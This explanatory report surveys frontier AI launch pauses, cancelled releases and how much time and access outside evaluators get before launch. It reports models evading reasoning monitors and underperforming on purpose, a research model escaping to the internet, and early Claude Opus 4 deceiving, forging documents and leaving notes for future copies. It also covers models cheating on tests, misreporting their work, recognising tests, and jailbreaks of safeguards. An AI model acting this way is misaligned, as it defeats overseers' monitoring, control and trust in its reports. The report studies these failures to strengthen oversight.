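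One important measure got worse. OpenAI's monitors partly work by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling that text and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI launched it anyway because it was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. That may have been reasonable, but it shows that a worrying test result doesn't necessarily stop a release.

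OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes tests by two outside evaluators, UK AISI and Apollo Research. But the company attributed the August pause to its internal evaluations and expert assessments, and when it announced the pause, it was still promising to work with governments and safety organisations on further tests. The evidence therefore supports a link between OpenAI's own tests and the pause, with the Hugging Face incident as an additional cause of the tighter safeguards. It doesn't establish that an outside evaluator changed the launch.

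Altman told customers that Astra had taken "some extra time" to meet OpenAI's safety and alignment standards, and that they would find it "worth the wait". In the same message he called it the best model in the world for cybersecurity, among other things. Safety was clearly part of the sales pitch, but OpenAI had announced the pause almost four weeks before the launch, so it can't have invented the pause afterwards to explain a late product.

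### A second pause and a cancelled launch

On 20 September, less than three weeks after the Astra launch, another research model, still in training, exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, according to the company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut off internet access for models in training, as it explained on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

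One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This is outside evidence that OpenAI's tests found at least one real problem. The evidence for the other repairs is weaker. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

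OpenAI launched other models during the pause in training. According to its own list of releases, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. Finished models don't need more training, so a company can pause training and still release them.

OpenAI called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*).

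This is a stronger case than a vague delay, because OpenAI had planned a launch for a particular month and gave specific reasons for cancelling it. But the problems it cited are also product faults. Even a business with no interest in AI safety needs to know what an agent did while preparing the company's accounts.

OpenAI may have had practical reasons as well. Fixing GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have required more training, which was on hold when the cancellation became public, so an October launch may already have been difficult. The company could also sell GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's standard price to developers, so it lost less by not releasing a new Astra.

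OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company had planned to release an upgraded Astra in October, so customers got it 17 to 47 days late, depending on the intended day. OpenAI offered it through its work and coding products and to developers, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

If OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it misreported its work, its successor should have been clearly better in that respect. But OpenAI released a model that was worse on one such measure than GPT-6 Astra, which it already sold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, reports that both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

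It could still have been much better than the cancelled version. The comparison in that passage is with GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether OpenAI fixed enough of the fault or accepted a lower standard. Scores for GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tests would help settle the question.

Other results also got worse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Both new models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests. OpenAI adjusted what they refuse in response, but Mowshowitz thinks this only partly fixed the problem. He also argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is falling behind on alignment, because he expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder as models improve.

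OpenAI also had commercial reasons to launch by then. Bloomberg noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. There is no direct evidence that either affected the date. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a flagship model for several weeks, but weaker evidence that it will wait until it has fixed the fault it cited.

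OpenAI expects more delays of this kind. Its November policy statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the statement, says OpenAI accepts that this will slow its releases. The report also describes a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds. Stopping models faster could shorten future pauses, because staff could halt one dangerous task before it affects others.

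### Counting the launches that went ahead

Companies choose which of these decisions to disclose, so a fairer count starts with models selected by a criterion other than disclosure. Of the nine models that set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index between February and September 2026, one, GPT-6 Astra, has a documented safety-related delay. It also has a documented restriction.

That gives a minimum of one in nine, or 11%. The other eight launches are unclassified and may or may not have gone ahead unchanged, so the true number could be anywhere from one to nine.

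A model belongs in the "no public evidence" category if a search of its launch documents and press coverage finds no safety-related delay or restriction. Putting it in the "no effect" category requires evidence that the company launched it as planned, such as a dated internal schedule. Companies rarely publish such schedules, so many models would end up under "no public evidence" even if someone checked all of them. The sample also misses most models that companies withhold completely, because a model without a public score can't set a record.

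The table lists a second sample of nine language models, which OpenAI launched or planned to launch between September and mid-November 2026, including one that was withheld. This group is different from the nine record-setters, though GPT-6 Astra is in both.

| Model | Launch | Documented safety-related delay or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes: delayed, with restricted cyber functions |
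| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | None in the launch list |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | None in the launch list |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | None in the launch list |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Yes: withheld |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | None in the launch list |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Yes: selected vetted customers first |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Yes: version with fewer cyber refusals limited to approved customers |
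| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | No delay or restriction identified, but OpenAI adjusted what it refuses |

Four of the nine have a documented delay or restriction, and all four are either top-end Astra models or built for hacking. This pattern fits OpenAI's claim that it takes more care with more dangerous models. It also means safety decisions left much of the company's product line available, including a cheaper model it advertised as nearly as good.

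The four entries marked "None in the launch list" are weak evidence. OpenAI's list describes each product in a sentence or two, mostly to promote it, and wouldn't normally mention a week of extra testing. System cards or outside testers' reports might show changes to those models too. The sample also covers only one company, during a few unusual months when it was recovering from two serious incidents, so four in nine is not a reliable estimate for the industry.

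### What triggered each change

The companies mostly attributed these decisions to their own tests and incidents involving their own models. The expert assessments of Astra may have included outsiders, but OpenAI did not name an external evaluator as the reason for the pause. METR and Redwood prompted OpenAI to fix its internal systems, and those fixes could make a later release safer without changing its date.

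The categories in the table overlap because an incident can also lead to new internal tests, as the Hugging Face attack did. The last column gives the best evidence about the cause.

| Change | Trigger | Type | Best evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 released in stages, 2019 | Fear of misuse | Company's own judgement | Company statement; public release dates |
| OpenAI's open-weight model postponed, July 2025 | Need for more safety tests | Internal tests | Company statement naming the planned date |
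| Claude Mythos Preview restricted, April 2026 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Company's own assessment | Company statement; visible access limits |
| Meta's Muse delayed | Safety and security work | Not specified | Zuckerberg's statement |
| Internal access to OpenAI's long-horizon model paused | Unwanted actions during internal use | Incident | Company report; public GitHub post |
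| OpenAI's training paused for two weeks, summer 2026 | Hugging Face attack; later, Astra's test results also kept work on hold | Incident and internal tests | Company reports; known attack |
| GPT-6 Astra delayed and restricted | Possible, then confirmed, Critical rating | Internal tests, with the incident shaping safeguards | Announcement weeks before launch; published framework |
| OpenAI's training paused for 11 days, September 2026 | Research model reached the internet | Incident | Company report; Brotli repair supports part of it |
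| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Failed tests of staying within its instructions and reporting honestly | Internal tests | Specific company statement; cancelled October launch |
| OpenAI's internal systems repaired | Weaknesses found by METR and Redwood | Outside evaluators | Evaluators confirmed the weaknesses but not the repairs |
| Claude Fable 5 suspended | Covered in the section on government orders and laws | Government | Covered in the same section |

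## How much time and access outside evaluators get before a launch

When companies have held a model back, they have mostly cited their own tests. Outside evaluators may have found little to worry about, or they may have had too little time and access to find problems, or to report them while the company could still act.

### Documented testing windows

Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, compiled in 2026, lists what companies and evaluators have disclosed about how much time outside evaluators get before a launch. Chen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, spot-checked and corrected the results, and advises readers to check the original documents.

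In the table below, the Opus 4.6 entries come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The GPT-5.5 entry comes from OpenAI's system card and a report by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. The Claude Sonnet 4 entry comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues. The other entries rely on Chen's quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports.

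| Model and launch | Evaluator | Time for testing | First access before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Individual experts | Not stated | About 7 months (start of recruitment) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | External testing groups | "a number of weeks" | Not stated |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Individual experts | Not stated | About 2.5 months |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 12 days | 15 days |
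| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 9 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Not stated |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Not stated |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | External evaluators | 1 week | Not stated |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 28 days |
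| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than 1 week | 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | US CAISI | 1 week | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | US CAISI | 1 week each for biology and cyber | Not stated |
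| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 21 days |

Fourteen entries give the length of the evaluation window in days or weeks. Ten of those windows lasted eight days or less, and none lasted longer than three weeks. Since September 2024, evaluators have first gotten access a median of 12 days before launch in cases where the date is known, which fits Dave Kasten's estimate that they often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

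Evaluators also need to finish early enough for the company to act on their results. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its release, and UK AISI finished testing Opus 4.5 about four days before its release. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before launch. A company can postpone a launch or adjust a filter in that time, but it would struggle to retrain a model and test it again. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 ended two weeks before launch, which left more time to make changes.

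The length of a window can also be misleading. SecureBio's eight days included only six weekdays. Besides automated tests, three of its experts spent about 22 hours in total questioning the model by hand, roughly one working day each.

Chen could list only models with a disclosed testing window, so these windows are not a random sample. Many other models had outside testing of unknown length. Even for GPT-5.5, OpenAI gives dates for SecureBio's tests but none in its accounts of the biological and cyber testing by CAISI and UK AISI.

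It is hard to tell which way this biases the table. A company has more reason to publicise a long testing window than a short one, which would make the windows in the table longer than is typical. But evaluators may mention their time mainly when it limited their work. METR, for example, wrote that it tested o3 and o4-mini "over only three weeks". The table also leaves out models that no outsider tested before launch, whose window was zero days.

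The table covers only three developers and stops in April 2026, so it can't show whether later testing windows were longer. Outside testing continued after that month, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes one example.

### The 20-business-day standard

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign, calls at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, says evaluators often need at least that long for substantially new systems.

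UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, which is 15% of 20 business days, and SecureBio had six weekdays with GPT-5.5, which is 30%. METR came closest to the full 20 days with GPT-5. It received its first version of the model exactly 20 weekdays before launch, but its evaluation took three weeks, and Chen found no public information on whether METR's access lasted until the release. Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. The experts who tested GPT-4o may be an exception, since their work began about ten weeks before launch, but OpenAI didn't say how long each of them had.

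Evaluators with a shorter window had to leave things out. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses with basic prompting and existing tests, but usually can't design new tests, build the software that helps a model show its full abilities, or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. A shorter window doesn't prove that a company broke the Code, because half of the windows in the table are older than the Code, and it allows exceptions by referring to "most" risks and methods.

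### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

In one case, an evaluator decided it couldn't reach a conclusion before the launch. Apollo Research, which tests models for misalignment, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, so Apollo had at most eight weekdays before launch day. According to Chen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time to test than the dates suggest.

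In preliminary tests Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs often included remarks that it might be in a test. This makes its good behaviour weak evidence, because the model might act differently with real customers. Apollo judged that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It decided not to give a formal assessment and said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

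Apollo co-wrote and endorsed this account, which Anthropic published in the model's system card, so it is good evidence of why Apollo gave no assessment. It doesn't show that Anthropic refused to give Apollo more time. It also doesn't show that an extra month would have been enough, since a model that recognises tests is hard to assess however much time evaluators have.

Anthropic launched the model anyway, and its policy didn't require Apollo's approval. Anthropic also had results from its own tests and from two government institutes. An evaluator in Apollo's position can decline to vouch for a model, but that delays a launch only if the company has promised to wait for an answer.

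### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

Even if a model never recognises a test, a short evaluation can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something dangerous on each run, independent of the others. The chance that 300 runs all go well is 0.999^300, or about 74%, so an evaluator who does 300 runs has only about a 26% chance of seeing the failure.

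If p is the failure rate and n is the number of independent runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.**

Evaluators need about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, where p is the probability of the failure on each run. If the failure occurs once in 1,000 runs on average, they need about 3,000 runs.

| Failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 300 runs | Chance of seeing it in 3,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
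|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Almost 100% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | About 30,000 |

An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 runs can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. The rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 failures a day if customers ran the model a million times a day.

The same arithmetic applies to dangerous abilities. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an evaluator with time for only three attempts would have a 27% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

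Evaluators can do many runs at once, so a larger computing budget can partly make up for a short window. But people also have to check the results, and if a person needs ten minutes to read the record of each run, 3,000 runs take 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. Software can do much of this reading, but someone has to build it and check that it works.

The formula assumes that failures are random and that the tests resemble real use. If a model fails only under a particular condition, such as when it has access to a company's payroll, even a million runs without that condition will miss the failure. UK AISI gave a similar warning about its tests of Opus 4.6. It found no sabotage of AI safety research, but said the model might still do so extremely rarely, or only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

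The evidence is weakened further when models recognise tests, and a newer model can be better at recognising them while mentioning them less often. UK AISI found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when researchers asked each model to judge whether a single interaction was a test, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

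Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 runs in real use but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 45.5% of tests, its failure rate during testing falls to about 1 in 1,800. The chance of seeing a failure in 300 runs drops from 26% to 15%, and the evaluator needs about 5,500 runs instead of 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the model recognises every test, no number of runs will reveal the failure.

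This example probably overstates the problem for Opus 4.6, because a model that recognises a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently. It could understate the problem for other models, because a model may most easily recognise the elaborate scenarios that evaluators build to test for the most serious failures.

### What evaluators can see

Deeper access might solve this problem, but more runs won't. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can send requests and read the model's answers and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and some ability to retrain it. White-box access gives evaluators a full view of those workings and more control over retraining.

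Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, normally refuses to help attack power-station software. An evaluator who can only send requests to the finished product can't tell whether Heron lacks the skill or is withholding it. Access to a version without refusal training can settle that. If that version still fails, its written reasoning may show whether it was trying. Retraining Heron on examples of such attacks could bring out skills that ordinary requests miss, and a view of its internal activity might show that it had recognised the test. Larkfield's own test reports could show whether its staff had already found the problem.

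Evaluators need a version without safeguards to measure what a model can do, and the complete product to measure how well its safeguards work. The tests of GPT-5.5 show why. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version with the filters for dangerous biological content turned off, but the model itself could still refuse. It refused so often on one set of protein-design tasks that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions. With the filters off, SecureBio also couldn't measure how well the finished product would block dangerous requests. OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI versions that refused less.

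Evaluators may also test a version that differs from the one customers get. The versions of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested differed slightly from the released model, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the final one. UK AISI tested an early version of Opus 4.6, but later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the released model.

Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model, information about it and time into three access levels. The table shortens their lists.

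| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Requests, versions without refusal training, written reasoning, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, safeguards, brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also retraining on the evaluator's data, and the probabilities behind the model's word choices | Also detailed testing methods and settings | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
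| AL3 | Also full access to internal activity and custom retraining methods | Also detailed training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Major jumps, or when the launch depends on the results |

The researchers believe AL1 is the minimum that the EU Code requires and that companies could already provide AL2. But they base the levels on public information, which may not match what companies provide privately, and they acknowledge that people can read the Code differently. Most of the windows in the first table are too short to meet even AL1.

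They also report that no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, which matters because some of the most promising methods for testing models that recognise tests use the model's internal workings. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's own staff repeated some of their behavioural tests after suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test, which an evaluator who can only send requests can't do.

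Outside evaluators can also check a company's claims by reviewing its documents. Anthropic said CAISI and UK AISI would receive its internal report on Opus 4.6's capabilities with minimal redactions. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk, including the claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. Anthropic published the sabotage report five days after launching the model. In another case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own, but relying on that assurance requires trusting OpenAI.

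*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of confidence that an audit can provide. At the lowest, AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine particular AI systems. At AAL-2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole.

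AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, the highest level. By this standard, even the best outside reviews in early 2026 relied partly on trusting the company. Several of the researchers work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo, which could get more work if auditing expanded, but that doesn't make their description of current practice wrong.

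Brundage and colleagues note that when an assessment uses confidential information, the developer can substantially influence when it happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Some evaluators have since received access similar to an employee's, which could reduce the developer's influence in some of these areas.

### Why companies limit access

Charnock and colleagues describe several reasons a company might limit what evaluators get. These reasons come from the researchers, not from company statements.

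Security is one reason developers limit evaluators' access. A version without safeguards could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and an evaluator's notes on how to get past a filter would be useful to criminals. Another reason is to protect trade secrets. The probabilities behind a model's word choices can reveal details of its size and design, and an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

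Both reasons are stronger for deep access than for long access. Letting an evaluator send requests for 20 days instead of five exposes few extra secrets. Companies can also reduce the risks of deep access by keeping the model on their own servers, having evaluators work on site, or giving them accounts that expire. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably deal with most of the risk, although some newer privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome to use reliably at scale.

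Secrecy can also limit what the company learns. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic says the agency shares only high-level results and guidance with it, to protect sensitive nuclear information.

Late changes to a model are a better explanation for short windows. A company may keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so an evaluator who starts 20 business days earlier may test a version quite different from the one released. But evaluators can start with an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one, as SecureBio planned to do after the launch of GPT-5.5. If the company requires the repeat tests before launch, it has to stop changing the model a few days earlier.

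Outside evaluations also take up limited staff time, because employees must set up access, answer questions and protect confidential material. A standard contract and a single contact person would reduce that work. The competitive loss from delaying a launch is harder to avoid, because a typical leading model stays ahead for only about seven weeks.

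## What companies did with evaluators' findings before launch

An evaluator that finds a problem in the time it has still depends on the company to act. It normally tells the company first, sometimes in stages while testing continues. The company then decides how serious the problem is, whether to fix it and whether to delay the launch. The company may let the evaluator test the fixed version, and it chooses what to publish in the system card.

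The US government's first testing agreements, signed in 2024, did little to force companies to respond to evaluators' findings. Haven (2024) pointed out in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that the announcement listed no consequences for disregarding results and didn't define which findings would require action.

A company can respond to evaluators' findings by moving the launch date, changing the model or its safeguards, changing only the system card, or doing nothing that outsiders can see. The table sorts eight cases by the largest visible response.

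| Model and launch | Evaluator | Testing | Report | Visible response | Outside confirmation of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | Apollo Research | Early version, dates not stated | In the system card at launch | Model changed | None |
| Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025, and Opus 4.1 | UK AISI and US CAISI | Before and after launch | Public account on 12 September 2025 | Safeguards changed | General endorsement only |
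| ChatGPT agent, July 2025, and GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | UK AISI | From May 2025 | Repeatedly during testing | Safeguards changed | General endorsement only |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks, with access from 10 July | Interim report on 1 August | Nothing visible | No serious risk found |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Apollo Research | Dates not stated | In the system card at launch | System card only | No fix reported |
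| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | UK AISI | Dates not stated | Before launch | Safeguards changed | None from UK AISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | METR | Dates not stated | 26 June 2026 | Nothing visible | No fix reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | UK AISI | Pre-release version | Public post on 28 September 2026 | System card only | No fix reported |

None of the eight findings visibly moved a launch date.

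### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo was the bluntest of the eight, advising Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4 "either internally or externally". Anthropic had hired Apollo to test that version for sabotage and deception. Apollo reported that the model deceived people strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied, and that it sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. The model also forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading malicious software.

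Apollo also thought the attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. Its warning was about how often the model schemed, and applied only to the version Apollo had tested.

In its system card for the model, Anthropic wrote that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. It blamed most of the problem on the model's willingness to obey harmful system prompts, the top-level instructions that a developer gives a model. While investigating, staff found they had accidentally left out the only training dataset that contained such prompts. Fixing the problem took several kinds of changes to the training. Early versions complied almost every time a prompt told them to help sell sham medical products, while the final version was about as resistant as older Claude models.

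Anthropic launched the final version on 22 May 2025, rather than the early version Apollo had warned about. It published Apollo's advice in the system card, where the press learned of it, and Fortune (2025) reported it two days later. It is not clear that Apollo caused the change. An early version had also tried to source weapons-grade nuclear material when a prompt told it to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, and any company that found this in its own tests would have wanted to fix it before selling the model. Apollo's report may have made the repair more urgent or more thorough, but only Anthropic's internal records could show that.

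Nobody outside Anthropic confirmed the repair. The company had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model and relied on similar scenarios of its own. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" to hire Apollo, receive that advice and not hire it again for the final version. The commenter also thought companies that neither admit nor reduce such risks were far worse.

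Anthropic fairly objected that most of the tests included an instruction to pursue some goal "at any cost", and that details such as toy company names made them unrealistic. That makes it hard to say how the early version would have behaved with real customers. But running the same tests before and after the repair could still have shown whether the model schemed less.

### Weak safeguards found by government testers

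The best evidence that evaluators change products comes from attempts to break safeguards. In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and it continued through the launches of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes repeated rounds in which UK AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI strengthened it. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change product settings, enforce its usage rules better and retrain some of its classifiers.

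OpenAI also gave UK AISI unusually deep access. The testers could use versions of the model with some protections removed, read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and work without risking account bans. OpenAI didn't tie the work to one launch, so a finding that came too late for ChatGPT agent could still improve GPT-5.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak (a method that gets past safeguards on a wide range of requests), and they set off many warnings while developing one. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration and directs readers to the companies' accounts, but doesn't verify any particular fix. NIST wrote that those accounts describe "concrete security improvements" resulting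 from CAISI's work. These endorsements make it unlikely that the companies invented the improvements. But the endorsements are not very independent, because both institutes rely on the companies for access and benefit from showing that their work is useful.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 before it had finished every fix. It wrote in the system card that one of UK AISI's jailbreaks got past every layer of protection and "is being patched". FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 80 hours attacking the safeguards and didn't find a complete bypass that gave high-quality answers. It found weaker points, some of which OpenAI planned to deal with after the launch.

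OpenAI argued that an ordinary user developing UK AISI's jailbreak would have triggered many warnings and eventually been banned. This is a reasonable defence, since UK AISI worked with bans switched off. It also means OpenAI judged the remaining risk itself and went ahead with the launch.

Anthropic published a similar account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, on the same day as OpenAI, 12 September 2025. Anthropic says both institutes tested several versions of its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that method. But the testers found weaknesses before and after deployment, and Anthropic doesn't say which it fixed before a launch.

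CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent, but its best-known finding came from attacking the product after release, so the finding couldn't have changed OpenAI's decision to launch it. CAISI found two security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

Before GPT-5.5 launched, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards in six hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. UK AISI wasn't able to properly test that version.

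The outside testers' results are better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, but OpenAI organised the testing and reported the results. It would have been more convincing if UK AISI, which had already bypassed the safeguards once, had tried again and failed. Transformer concludes that the public has to rely on OpenAI's word, though it accepts that the new safeguards may well be strong.

### What METR took on trust

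UK AISI could show OpenAI a working attack, but METR's questions about GPT-5 were harder to answer with a demonstration. METR assessed whether the model could make AI researchers more than ten times faster, mislead them about its abilities or sabotage their work, or survive and copy itself without human help. It tentatively found all of these unlikely, and expected them to stay unlikely after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

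Part of the evidence was GPT-5's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated it at 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. This fitted the long-term trend and seemed far too short for the model to pose the dangers METR was considering.

METR also needed to know that the model wasn't hiding its abilities and that METR's own methods weren't missing them. For this it relied partly on statements from OpenAI, which the GPT-5 system card summarises:

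- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.
- Its training had not put direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The capabilities METR measured were in line with the increase in computing power used for training.
- OpenAI had no particular reason to think the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance.

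METR could check some of this indirectly. It used an automated monitor to review 789 test runs and found no clear evidence that GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose. But staff who read some of the model's reasoning found that it sometimes described the situation as a test, and in one case correctly identified the exact task. Only OpenAI knew whether it had trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning. If it had, the monitor's result would mean much less.

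METR said the background information it received about GPT-5 gave it much more confidence than it had in earlier pre-deployment evaluations. It used the same approach a few months later for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and wrote that many of its checks "rely on specific assurances by OpenAI". METR removed some details of the list of assurances from its public GPT-5 report, but Lucas Sato of METR later said this did not affect the conclusions.

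No visible change followed METR's work on GPT-5, but METR hadn't found a serious risk, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI ignored it. METR did note that if it had found one, the best time to act would already have passed when it got access. These dangers can arise when a company uses a model internally or when someone steals it, so delaying the launch would have come too late to prevent them.

### METR on GPT-5.6 Sol

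In June 2026, METR (2026) couldn't get a reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated too often. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or breaks the rules of the task instead of solving it. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

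| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. METR still concluded that Sol wasn't significantly beyond other leading models and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based that conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the main finding again depended partly on the company's information.

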